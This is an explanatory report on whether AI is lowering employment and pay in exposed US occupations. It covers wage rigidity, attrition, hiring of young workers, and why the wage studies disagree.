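Workers seem to tolerate a pay freeze better than a pay cut. Akerlof and colleagues report that most people consider a cut unfair except in extreme circumstances, but don't object in the same way when a firm fails to raise pay during high inflation. Their tolerance probably has limits, since the employers Bewley interviewed expected a rapid fall in real pay to damage morale.

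Unions may be able to prevent inflation from eroding real wages. In the private sector, wages and salaries rose by 4.3% for union workers and 3.0% for other workers over the year to September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Only the union workers' pay rose faster than prices. The gap isn't an exact measure of union power, because union workers may have been catching up after earlier inflation and they work in different industries. But an employer that has to grant rises of 4.3% can't count on inflation to lower its real wages.

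A more basic problem is that inflation makes a frozen wage easier to afford only if the value of the work rises in money terms, and it may not when AI can do the work instead. Take the earlier worker, who earns $60,000 and adds $12,000 of value beyond what AI can do, when AI would cost $40,000. The employer would pay at most $52,000. If that whole amount rose by 3% a year, it would reach $60,000 in just under five years. But if the price of AI stays at $40,000, only the $12,000 rises with inflation, and reaching $60,000 takes about 17 years. If AI gets cheaper, the gap may never close.

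Higher energy prices have a similar drawback. They reduce what clerks can buy with their pay, but they don't help an accounting firm that can't raise its own prices.

### Leaving jobs empty

Attrition cuts labour costs much faster than inflation does. If 15% of staff leave each year and the employer replaces none of them, headcount is down by 15% after one year, 28% after two and 39% after three. At that rate, an employer with 1,000 clerks would have 900 after about eight months.

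The wage bill may fall more slowly than headcount, because the people who leave are often young and paid less than average. If the clerks who leave earn $42,000 and the average for all staff is $50,000, losing 15% of the staff cuts the wage bill by 12.6%.

A leaving rate of 15% is not high by American standards. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) reports 5.2 million separations in October, or about one for every thirty employees. But that total includes layoffs and departures from jobs that last only weeks, so turnover among bookkeeping clerks is probably much lower.

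Attrition also slows when many employers rely on it, because people mostly resign when they have another job to go to. One accounting firm that stops hiring can wait for its clerks to find work elsewhere, but if every firm stops hiring clerks, the clerks have fewer places to go. Ahn and Carollo found that job-switching has already fallen more among workers with high AI exposure than among others.

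Even if the job market didn't change, attrition would slow because the people most likely to leave go first. Suppose half of the clerks have a 25% chance of leaving each year and the other half a 5% chance. The overall leaving rate starts at 15% but falls below 13% in the third year. By the end of that year, headcount is down 36%, compared with 39% if the rate had stayed at 15%.

Rigid pay itself has a larger effect, because it discourages people from quitting. Ehrlich and Montes estimated that it lowered the leaving rate at German workplaces by 7.4 percentage points. If the clerks' leaving rate fell by the same amount, from 15% to 7.6%, headcount would fall by only 21% in three years.

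The latest US figures are mixed on whether workers can easily change jobs. Reuters describes hiring as lacklustre and layoffs as historically low. But openings increased in October in finance and professional services. Irwin (2026) regards both fields as vulnerable to AI in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. If employers fill those jobs, office workers elsewhere will find it easier to leave theirs.

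### Pay outside the base wage

Bonuses are the most flexible part of pay and accounted for most of the falls in pay in the ADP records. But a bonus can only fall to zero. A programmer with a $100,000 salary and a $10,000 bonus loses 9% of total pay when the bonus disappears, while a clerk with a $500 bonus loses 1%.

Commissions probably make labour costs somewhat more flexible for sales workers. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics index, the quarterly change in employers' costs for sales workers ranged from −0.1% to 1.4% between September 2024 and September 2026. For managers and professionals, it stayed between 0.7% and 1.0%. The index doesn't show whether commissions caused the difference. Employers' costs for sales workers fell in only one of the nine quarters.

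Paying staff partly in shares offers a different kind of flexibility, because the shares lose value when the company does badly, without anyone deciding to cut pay. This helps a firm in trouble, but it is less useful to a firm profiting from AI, because its share price may well rise while it needs fewer programmers.

Private employers' benefit costs rose by 3.9% over the year to September, faster than wages. Health insurance is a large part of the reason. Its cost to employers rose by 5.7% over the year to early 2026, according to Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs site Indeed. Suppose an employer spends $20,000 a year on benefits for a clerk who earns $50,000. If the salary is frozen and benefits rise by 3.9%, the total cost of employing the clerk rises by 1.1%. With inflation at 3.7%, that total falls by 2.5% in real terms, while the salary alone falls by 3.6%.

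When health insurance premiums rise, employers might make staff pay a larger share or give smaller pay rises. Berger (2026), in *“Q3” Employment Cost Index (Preview)*, asks whether surging health costs explain part of the slowdown in US wage growth. The index published four days later is consistent with a small effect. Total labour costs grew by 3.4% in both the year to June and the year to September, while wage growth slipped from 3.2% to 3.1%.

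Cutting hours suits a fall in demand well, because the employer pays for less work without laying anyone off. If 1,000 clerks each work 10% fewer hours, they do the work of 900. US employers as a whole have not cut hours. The average working week grew by 0.6% over the year to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026), which offset most of a 0.7% fall in real hourly pay. Hours may still have fallen in some occupations. For salaried staff, though, a shorter week saves money only if the salary falls too, and they may see that as a pay cut.

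Delayed promotions and heavier workloads are harder to measure. The Employment Cost Index tracks the cost of a fixed set of jobs, so it doesn't fall when a clerk waits an extra year for promotion or handles more accounts in the same hour. The savings are probably modest. If a tenth of clerks are normally promoted each year with a 10% pay rise, postponing all promotions by a year lowers the wage bill by about 1%. Getting 5% more work from the same staff lowers the labour cost of each set of accounts by nearly 5%. But an employer that relies on goodwill can't get another 5% every year, and workers who resent the extra load may do it badly or leave.

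### When rigidity binds

Most of the savings outside base pay can be made only once, so freezes and attrition have to do most of the work over several years. If a is the share of staff who leave each year, the most that an employer can lower its real wage bill in a year without cutting pay or dismissing anyone is roughly:

largest yearly fall = 1 − (1 − a) ÷ (1 + inflation)

Rigidity binds when the required yearly fall is larger than this. The table assumes 3% inflation and an AI system that eventually lowers what employers are willing to spend on clerks' pay by 40% in real terms. Slow adoption over ten years requires a fall of 5% a year, and fast adoption over two years requires 22.5%.

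| Clerks who leave each year | Largest yearly fall | Slow adoption (5% a year) | Fast adoption (22.5% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.5% | Enough | Not enough |
| 7.6% | 10.3% | Enough | Not enough |
| None | 2.9% | Not enough | Not enough |

With slow adoption, employers need neither layoffs nor pay cuts unless almost nobody leaves. They could still hire a few people. With fast adoption and 15% of clerks leaving each year, employers would have to dismiss about 12% of the remaining clerks at the end of the two years, or cut their pay by that much. If only 7.6% leave each year, the figure is about 25%.

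An employer that avoids layoffs in this way may still leave people without work. Attrition reduces the number of clerks but doesn't lower their wage, so outsiders who would do the job for less still get no offer. Their prospects depend on whether real pay can fall as fast as the market-clearing wage, which fell by 8% in the original example. Employers can give nominal rises of almost 1% a year if that fall is spread over four years, but if it happens all at once, pay stays too high for nearly three years even under a complete freeze.

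## Have exposed workers lost jobs since 2022?

If employers have adjusted to AI mainly through attrition, the losses have fallen on people they would otherwise have hired. US payroll records since 2022 show this pattern among young workers, but researchers disagree about how large the losses are and how much of them AI caused.

### Young workers in US payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The study follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 through June 2026, all at firms that used ADP's payroll service throughout that period. It ranks occupations by AI exposure and divides them into fifths.

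It finds no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths between 2022 and 2026 and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower in 2026 than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

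The shortfall comes mainly from lower hiring. People leave the 22–25 group every year by turning 26, so the group shrinks if employers don't recruit enough replacements. Since 2022, hiring and separation rates (resignations and dismissals together) have fallen at all ages. Young workers' separation rates fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in other jobs, whereas extra layoffs would have raised them in exposed jobs relative to the rest. A drop in resignations could have offset some extra layoffs, but the gap in hiring rates opened after 2022.

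The losses are also largest where AI does the work instead of helping a person do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of conversations with its AI system, Claude, by whether they automate a task or assist the user. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations typically differ) of automation. Assistive use was associated with no such decline, and with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

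### How much of the gap survives closer checks

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations. They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, allowing for other differences between them. The table shows how much less young workers' employment grew in the most exposed fifth, with a 95% margin of error calculated from the published standard errors.

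| Differences between occupations allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three together | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and the remainder could be due to chance. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have become warier of recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. In that case, the smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect. But graduate jobs may have suffered because AI is good at using textbook knowledge and can do more of the work, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't separate the two explanations because college graduates make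 up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

The gap was already changing before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline reversed the pandemic boom, returning exposed jobs to roughly their old relative position by November 2022. The other 17 points are harder to explain as a return to normal.

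The start date is uncertain too. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, found a significant decline only from 2024 once they allowed for each firm's overall rise or fall in employment. They attribute the earlier losses at least partly to causes other than AI. In their August revision, they add that these within-firm estimates changed more than their other estimates when they improved their data processing.

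The biggest doubt is whether the figures hold for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2.2 points and could be zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing much better than others and ADP shows them doing slightly worse.

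Some of the discrepancy may come from the Census Bureau's revised population estimates, which affect how the survey counts people. The ADP sample also leans towards large firms and excludes new ones, so some young people may have found exposed jobs at employers outside it. Applying the 19% to the whole US economy would be unwise, but the close agreement in office-based industries suggests the loss there is real.

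### Employers that adopted AI

If AI caused the decline, employers that use it should have cut junior jobs more than those that don't. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) tested this with online résumés from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. It counted a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up less than 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

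In the May 2026 version of the study, junior employment at adopting firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of the start of 2023. Senior employment continued on its previous trend. Most of the decline came from lower hiring, and junior staff at adopting firms became less likely to leave.

Adopting firms are larger and may differ in other ways, but junior employment at the two groups had moved in parallel since 2015. In a further check around each firm's first such advertisement, junior employment showed no unusual movement in the two years before it, began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after two years.

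The drop in junior jobs in early 2023 came too soon for most firms to have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, to avoid having to cut them later. If that is right and employers overestimated AI, some of the junior jobs could come back.

By contrast, Danish evidence suggests that AI chatbots have not reduced employment in exposed occupations. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official employment records. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, accountants, customer support specialists and software developers. Early-career employment had declined in several of them, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots had not cut total hours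 or early-career jobs relative to workplaces that didn't.

Early-career workers' share of employment in these occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The estimates imply that AI adoption explains at most about 0.14 points of that fall, or roughly a quarter, even on the least favourable reading of the data.

The two studies may disagree because they define adoption differently. About 43% of the Danish workplaces encouraged chatbot use, which may mean little more than letting staff use one to draft emails. A firm that recruits a specialist to build AI into its work probably plans bigger changes. The Danish comparison would also miss employers that hadn't yet adopted AI but stopped hiring juniors because they expected it to improve, a possibility Humlum and Vestergaard mention. The Danish data end in December 2024, while the US gap has continued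 to widen.

Norway has the highest workplace use of generative AI in Europe, at 35% of workers in 2025. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers there saw a slight negative effect on people at the start of their careers, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Layoffs in California

California's unemployment insurance records are better for detecting layoffs because claimants state their previous occupation. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. The most exposed group made 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the researchers do not consider the increase statistically significant.

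However, monthly claims from people with a bachelor's degree who had worked in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still around 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area and remained high there.

Most of the increase came within eight months of ChatGPT's release, when technology firms were cutting back after the pandemic, so AI is unlikely to explain the peak. Claims stayed higher into 2026, which is harder to attribute to the pandemic. Still, claims vary with the seasons, and the records don't show whether a claimant's former employer used AI.

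Hyman and colleagues also checked whether AI layoffs would show up in the records. They estimated that 58% of the workers affected by mass layoffs at six large employers that had publicly blamed AI claimed benefits within ten weeks. The records can therefore show large layoffs among experienced staff. They are much less informative about beginners, who often haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits, and they can't include people who never got a first job.

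These findings are consistent with the payroll evidence but qualify it. Some experienced graduates in exposed jobs, especially in technology, lost work, while the employment shortfall among young workers came mainly from fewer job openings.

### The job market in late 2026

US employers overall were hiring slowly in late 2026 but laying off few people. They hired 5.365 million people in October, or 3.4% of employment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, puts layoffs that month at 1.567 million, about 1% of employment.

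PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the number of US jobs fell by 6,000 in November, although economists had expected a rise of 90,000. With the revised figures for September and October from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), employers added an average of only 47,000 jobs a month over the three months. Yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

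Job openings are a more hopeful sign. Irwin reports that they rose from 4% of all jobs, filled and unfilled, in December 2025 to 4.6% in October 2026. But the number of people hired fell by 104,000 in October.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger shortfall in white-collar work. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. The researchers say the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

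That number depends heavily on the assumed path. Lowering the assumed growth in white-collar employment after 2019 by 0.3 percentage points a year would cut the number of missing jobs by nearly half. The recent decline doesn't depend on this assumption. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the difference.

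Recent graduates should be among the first to suffer if entry-level office jobs disappear. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for this effect in a monthly government household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had finished studying. They focused on June to August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

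Unemployment in this group did not jump in the summer of 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

The result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline, because Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the four previous summers, and a decline that began in 2023 would already have lowered employment in some of them. The result also doesn't measure whether graduates found the kind of work they wanted, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a restaurant counts as employed.

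### Why a hiring freeze barely raises unemployment

Unemployment depends on how quickly people lose jobs as well as on how quickly they find them. When the two flows balance, the rate is:

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

Here s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find work. Suppose s is 1% and f is 24%, so unemployment is 4%. If hiring slows and f falls to 20%, unemployment rises to 4.8%. But if layoffs also become rarer and s falls to 0.83%, unemployment stays at 4%, even though the average search for work lengthens from about four months to five.

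A freeze that affects only beginners has an even smaller effect because there are few of them. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. The shortfall of 210 jobs per 1,000 therefore equals at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. If a quarter of the people who missed out were unemployed and the rest had other jobs or were studying, the unemployment rate would be about 0.3 percentage points higher. The national effect is probably smaller still, since exposed jobs make up a larger share of the ADP sample than of the economy.

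Some people who miss out on jobs aren't counted as unemployed. The official measure generally includes only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so it leaves out graduates who go back to university or stop searching for a while. The unemployment rate can therefore be 4% despite a serious loss of openings for beginners.

### What falling hiring says about rigid pay

If employers can't cut starting pay and current staff are costly to replace, hiring should fall with few layoffs. But the same could happen with flexible pay if AI has made beginners' work worth much less. In the earlier example, a new clerk's work was worth $51,000 a year. The employer would hire at $44,000, the least an outsider would accept, but not at $50,000, so rigid pay prevented the hire. If AI lowers the value of that work to $40,000, the employer won't hire even at $44,000. The employment figures look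 the same in both cases, as long as experienced clerks remain worth their pay.

Hosseini and Lichtinger found some evidence that AI replaces junior tasks in particular. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in AI-adopting firms' advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior ones. This supports the idea that the value of beginners' work has fallen, but doesn't show whether it has fallen below the pay they would accept.

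A general hiring slump could also hurt young workers, even without AI or rigid pay. A firm with 1,000 staff that loses 15% a year needs 150 recruits to stay the same size. If workers get nervous and only 10% leave, it needs 100. Beginners in exposed occupations may suffer more than others because many of these jobs require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later and depend on hiring at that age. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, which a slump alone doesn't easily explain.

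Remote work is another possible cause, since beginners may be harder to train at a distance. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that research based on online profiles and job advertisements found a much weaker link between AI and employment after accounting for remote work. In their own data, the gap remained among workers who can't easily work from home, such as bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

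Rigid pay can't be the whole explanation either, because it doesn't explain why beginners and experienced workers fared differently. Employers rarely lower the pay they offer for experienced jobs, yet the ADP records show no comparable cut in hiring for older workers in exposed occupations. Something must first have reduced demand for beginners. Rigid starting pay could then have led employers to cut more openings than they would have if pay were flexible. To test this, researchers would need to compare employers that lower starting pay when demand falls with employers that don't, and see which stopped hiring beginners.

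## Has the pay of exposed workers fallen, and why do studies disagree?

Evidence on pay could help show whether rigid wages have reduced the number of jobs for beginners, but it conflicts. US payroll records show almost no relation between AI exposure and pay since 2022. Official wage statistics and online job data suggest that pay in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 5–11% relative to pay in the least exposed ones.

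Wage compression on this scale can happen without pay cuts. If pay in jobs with little exposure rises by 3.5% a year, workers in an occupation that falls 4.9% behind over three years still get rises of about 1.8% a year. Starting pay that falls 10.8% behind over three and a half years ends up almost unchanged in dollars.

### Base pay in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that trends in inflation-adjusted base pay in the ADP records differ little across age groups and levels of exposure. However, a composition effect could hide a fall in these averages.

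The researchers therefore looked at job-stayers and new hires separately. Real base pay has grown more slowly for job-stayers in exposed occupations, older workers included. Starting pay shows no clear relation to exposure among young new hires, and has risen slightly faster in exposed jobs among older ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider these differences small compared with the gap of about 20 percentage points in young workers' employment. But even a gap of a few per cent in pay would be a sizeable part of the adjustment in the clerks' example, where an 8% fall was enough to bring supply and demand back into line.

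Sticky wages, one of the explanations they suggest, fit only part of the pattern. We would expect current staff to protect their pay better than newcomers do, but here job-stayers have fallen slightly behind. Perhaps employers can give small rises to staff who have few other offers, but must match the going rate to recruit anyone. Employers who hire fewer people may also pick stronger candidates, whose higher pay would hide a fall in what the job itself pays.

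Young software developers are a partial exception. Their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay after ChatGPT came out, although the gap later narrowed. This may be because firms stopped hiring their lowest-paid engineers.

### Lower wages in exposed occupations

Azar and colleagues used two sets of data on industries that employ many office workers, including information, finance and professional services. For 2018 to 2025 they took median hourly wages from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a federal survey of employers. They compared occupations within the same industry and year, using a model that amounts to:

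log real wage = permanent level for the job + industry's change that year + β × AI exposure + remote-work adjustment

Between 2022 and 2025, pay in jobs at the 90th percentile of AI exposure fell by an estimated 4.9% relative to pay in jobs at the 10th. This figure comes from a coefficient on exposure (β) of −0.083 for 2025, where exposure is measured from 0 to 1 and the two percentiles are about 0.6 apart. The study found no systematic difference in trends before 2022 and no detectable change in employment afterwards.

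The other data come from Revelio, a company that compiles online professional profiles and job advertisements. The team used them to compare occupations within the same firm and year, while allowing for changes in each local labour market. By June 2026, advertised wages had fallen by 8.7% between the same two points of the exposure scale, and starting wages by 10.8%. Larger falls make sense here, because pay for new jobs responds to the market faster than pay for existing employees.

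By 2026, starting wages had fallen by about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones. The estimated 1.8% fall in senior positions could be due to chance. Rank mattered more than age, as junior pay fell in every age group and the largest estimated fall was for junior workers over 40. The pay losses therefore extend well beyond the young workers whose employment has weakened.

Workers whose profiles list generative AI skills start on 8–9% higher pay than comparable colleagues. Yet among workers in the same firm, occupation and city, starting wages fell more where some listed such skills than where none did. A worker might gain by learning to use AI even as pay in the occupation falls overall. But people choose which skills to list, so the pay gap between colleagues can't show how learning to use AI affects pay.

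### Fewer moves between employers

Azar and colleagues also found that the share of workers in exposed jobs who move directly to another employer in a year fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 28.8% of its earlier level. They detected no change in moves into lasting non-employment. Fewer moves between employers could hold down pay, since people often get a rise by changing jobs or threatening to.

To test whether employers have gained power over wages, the researchers estimated how strongly pay affects whether workers leave. Firms may raise pay because they expect people to leave, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers used the part of each firm's pay policy that they could estimate from its other occupations. In the most exposed fifth of the scale, a 1% rise in pay reduced the chance of leaving by about 5.2% before ChatGPT and by about 2.9% afterwards.

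A standard formula turns this number, e, into the gap between what a worker produces and what the employer pays:

gap as a share of pay = 1 ÷ (2 × e)

The gap between the value of what workers produce and what they earn widens from 9.7% of pay to 17.0%. A clerk whose work is worth $54,850 would earn $50,000 with a 9.7% gap and about $46,900 with a 17.0% gap, a fall of 6%.

Azar and colleagues treat this calculation as an illustration, because the formula leaves out bargaining, morale and pay equity, which all affect pay decisions. Departures also became less sensitive to pay in less exposed jobs, though by a smaller amount, which suggests that a general slowdown in job-changing played some part. Workers in the most exposed jobs still respond more strongly to pay than workers in the least exposed jobs did before ChatGPT.

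They add that falling demand for exposed work could produce the same pattern without a separate increase in employers' power. In either case, employers can give smaller pay rises with less fear that workers will quit.

### The Apollo study

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), published by the investment firm Apollo Global Management, reports a similar result based on records of how people use Claude. It counts an occupation as highly exposed if people already use Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. It compares OEWS wages in these occupations with wages in others from 2015 to 2025, and finds that real pay grew 6.7 percentage points less in the highly exposed ones after ChatGPT's release. This figure is a difference in average pay levels before and after the release, not an annual gap.

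Slok, Apollo's chief economist, concludes that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs. In April, he had argued that AI did not yet show up in macroeconomic data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*).

The evidence that employers have spared jobs is weak. Edlich and Slok's best estimate is that employment in exposed occupations fell by 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 21% to a rise of 11%. Some of their narrower estimates show large, statistically significant losses, such as 41% in exposed occupations in the second-lowest quarter of the wage distribution and 27% in exposed service occupations. These large estimates are probably due more to the small sample than to AI, but they don't support the claim that jobs were spared.

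Edlich and Slok's finding that the lowest-paid quarter lost most, with a fall of 10.7%, depends on a handful of occupations. Only 11 of the 321 occupations in their study count as highly exposed, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. That is an average of fewer than three in each of the four wage groups. Edlich and Slok advise caution about their largest figure, a 24% fall in service work.

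The choice of comparison group also affects the results. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) points out that data centre construction has raised pay for electricians and construction workers, whose jobs have little exposure. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute says in the CNBC report that companies that save money on software may spend it elsewhere and raise other workers' pay. Part of the pay gap could therefore reflect gains in other jobs rather than losses in exposed ones. This is less of a problem for Azar and colleagues, who compare workers within the same industry or firm and leave out construction.

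### Simple tasks and expert tasks

Exposure to AI doesn't have to lower pay. According to the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, the effect depends on whether the technology removes simple tasks or ones that need rare expertise.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town can type in invoices, but only 200 of them can also judge the doubtful ones. If AI takes over the typing, employers need fewer clerks but can hire only from those 200. Employment falls and pay may rise. If AI instead judges the doubtful invoices and leaves clerks to scan paper and phone customers, all 1,000 people can do the job. Competition among them lowers pay, so employers may hire more clerks.

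Computers raised pay in some office jobs and lowered it in others. Over 40 years, the number of US accounting clerks fell by 32% while their pay rose by 39%, according to Autor and Thompson's figures, as reported by 凤凰网. The number of inventory clerks rose by 175% and their pay fell by 13%. A score that rated both occupations as exposed to computers would have predicted neither outcome, and an average across the two could show little change in pay.

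Something similar may be happening with AI. Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (not the Davis who surveyed laid-off workers in Illinois), compared pay growth since late 2022 with AI exposure in 205 occupations and found no relationship. He reports in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* that average weekly pay in computer systems design is up 16.7% since then, compared with 7.5% nationwide, even though employment in the sector is down 5%.

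The result changed when Davis allowed for the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners in the same occupation, which has a median of 40%. Where experience earned no premium, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure went with pay growing 0.28 percentage points a year more slowly. At the median premium there was almost no difference, and in occupations with very high premiums pay grew about 0.2 points faster. Davis's explanation is that a beginner's expertise is textbook knowledge, which is only the simple part of an experienced worker's job. AI that supplies this knowledge would then replace beginners and make experienced workers more valuable.

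Davis concludes that experience is becoming more valuable in exposed occupations. But the calculation uses a single estimate of each occupation's experience premium, the extra pay experienced workers get over beginners, and doesn't track how it changed. Fewer openings for beginners could produce the same result, because losing beginners raises average pay most where the premium is highest. In an occupation with 20 beginners on $50,000 and 80 experienced workers on $100,000, losing four beginners' jobs raises average pay by 1.9% although nobody gets a rise. If the experienced workers earn only $55,000, the same loss raises the average by 0.3%.

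Autor and Thompson's account fits Azar and colleagues' finding that junior pay has fallen most, but it can't fully explain what has happened to beginners. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs has fallen. If AI had only made these jobs easier to enter, more people should be doing them, so employers must also want less of the work.

Career choices could also keep pay steady. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) models young workers who choose a first occupation partly for the skills it will teach them. When automation makes an occupation less attractive, fewer of them enter it. The smaller supply of workers limits the fall in relative pay, even if wages are perfectly flexible. This takes years, so it is a better explanation for steady pay in the long run than in the first three years after ChatGPT's release.

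### Freelancers

Pay should fall fastest on online platforms where freelancers agree a new price for each job, because clients there have no long-serving staff to offend or pay scale to protect. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations on one large platform got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, so earnings per job fell by roughly 3%. Clients may have offered smaller jobs, though, rather than lower rates for the same work.

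FII Institute's *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) also cites freelance data as evidence of growing pressure on entry-level professional work. Data from freelance platforms show that AI can quickly reduce the market value of some work. These data don't show how much salaried pay would fall if employers could cut it freely, because clients can often hand a whole freelance job to AI, while an employee's job usually combines many tasks.

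### Why the results differ

The table compares the main US studies. Falls in pay are relative to less exposed occupations.

| Study | Workers and jobs covered | Measure of pay | Result for exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time staff at firms that use ADP | Real base pay | Little difference, with slightly slower growth for job-stayers |
| Azar and colleagues | Employees in office-based industries | Real median hourly wage (OEWS) | 4.9% fall by 2025 |
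| Azar and colleagues | New jobs in the same industries | Real starting wage, modelled | 10.8% fall by June 2026 |
| Edlich and Slok | 321 occupations in all industries | Real mean wage (OEWS) | 6.7 points less growth |
| Davis | 205 occupations | Average pay growth | No overall relationship |

Bonuses explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. The ADP figures cover only base pay, but the official wage statistics, which show a fall, also exclude overtime and year-end bonuses. The official statistics do include commissions and tips, which could account for some of the difference in sales and service jobs.

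The official statistics have a more serious problem, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics designs the OEWS to compare occupations at one point in time and warns that it is less suitable for tracking changes. Each year's figures combine answers that employers gave in six rounds over three years, and the Bureau updates older answers using broader wage trends, so a sudden change in pay takes years to show up fully. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, discusses how the OEWS should be used in research on AI and wage growth.

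This makes the timing of Azar and colleagues' estimates puzzling. About half of the answers behind the 2024 figures date from after ChatGPT's release, compared with about five-sixths for 2025. A steady effect of AI should have looked larger in 2025, but the estimated fall in pay shrank from 6.7% to 4.9%. The change may be due to chance, or large pay rises for low-paid workers in 2021 and 2022 may have entered the figures late, making office pay appear to fall relative to other pay. Such a delay could distort Edlich and Slok's estimates more than Azar and colleagues', because Edlich and Slok compare occupations across the whole economy.

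The estimate from official data also depends on a statistical adjustment. To compare similar jobs, Azar and colleagues gave more weight to jobs whose exposure was unusual for their type of occupation and industry. Without this step, the average fall in pay after 2022 shrinks from 4.6% to about 1.3%. With another version of the adjustment, it grows to almost 7%. Pay falls in every version, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

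Revelio's figures avoid the three-year delay but have other weaknesses. The company estimates starting wages with a model that combines job advertisements, pay that workers report on websites, visa applications and a government survey. If the model wrongly estimates how pay in exposed jobs is changing, the error could look like an effect of AI. Advertised wages don't depend on the model, and they fell almost as much. But several states and cities, including California and New York City, began requiring employers to advertise pay around the time ChatGPT came out. The advertisements that include wages may therefore cover a different mix of jobs than before, and the change may have been greater in office work.

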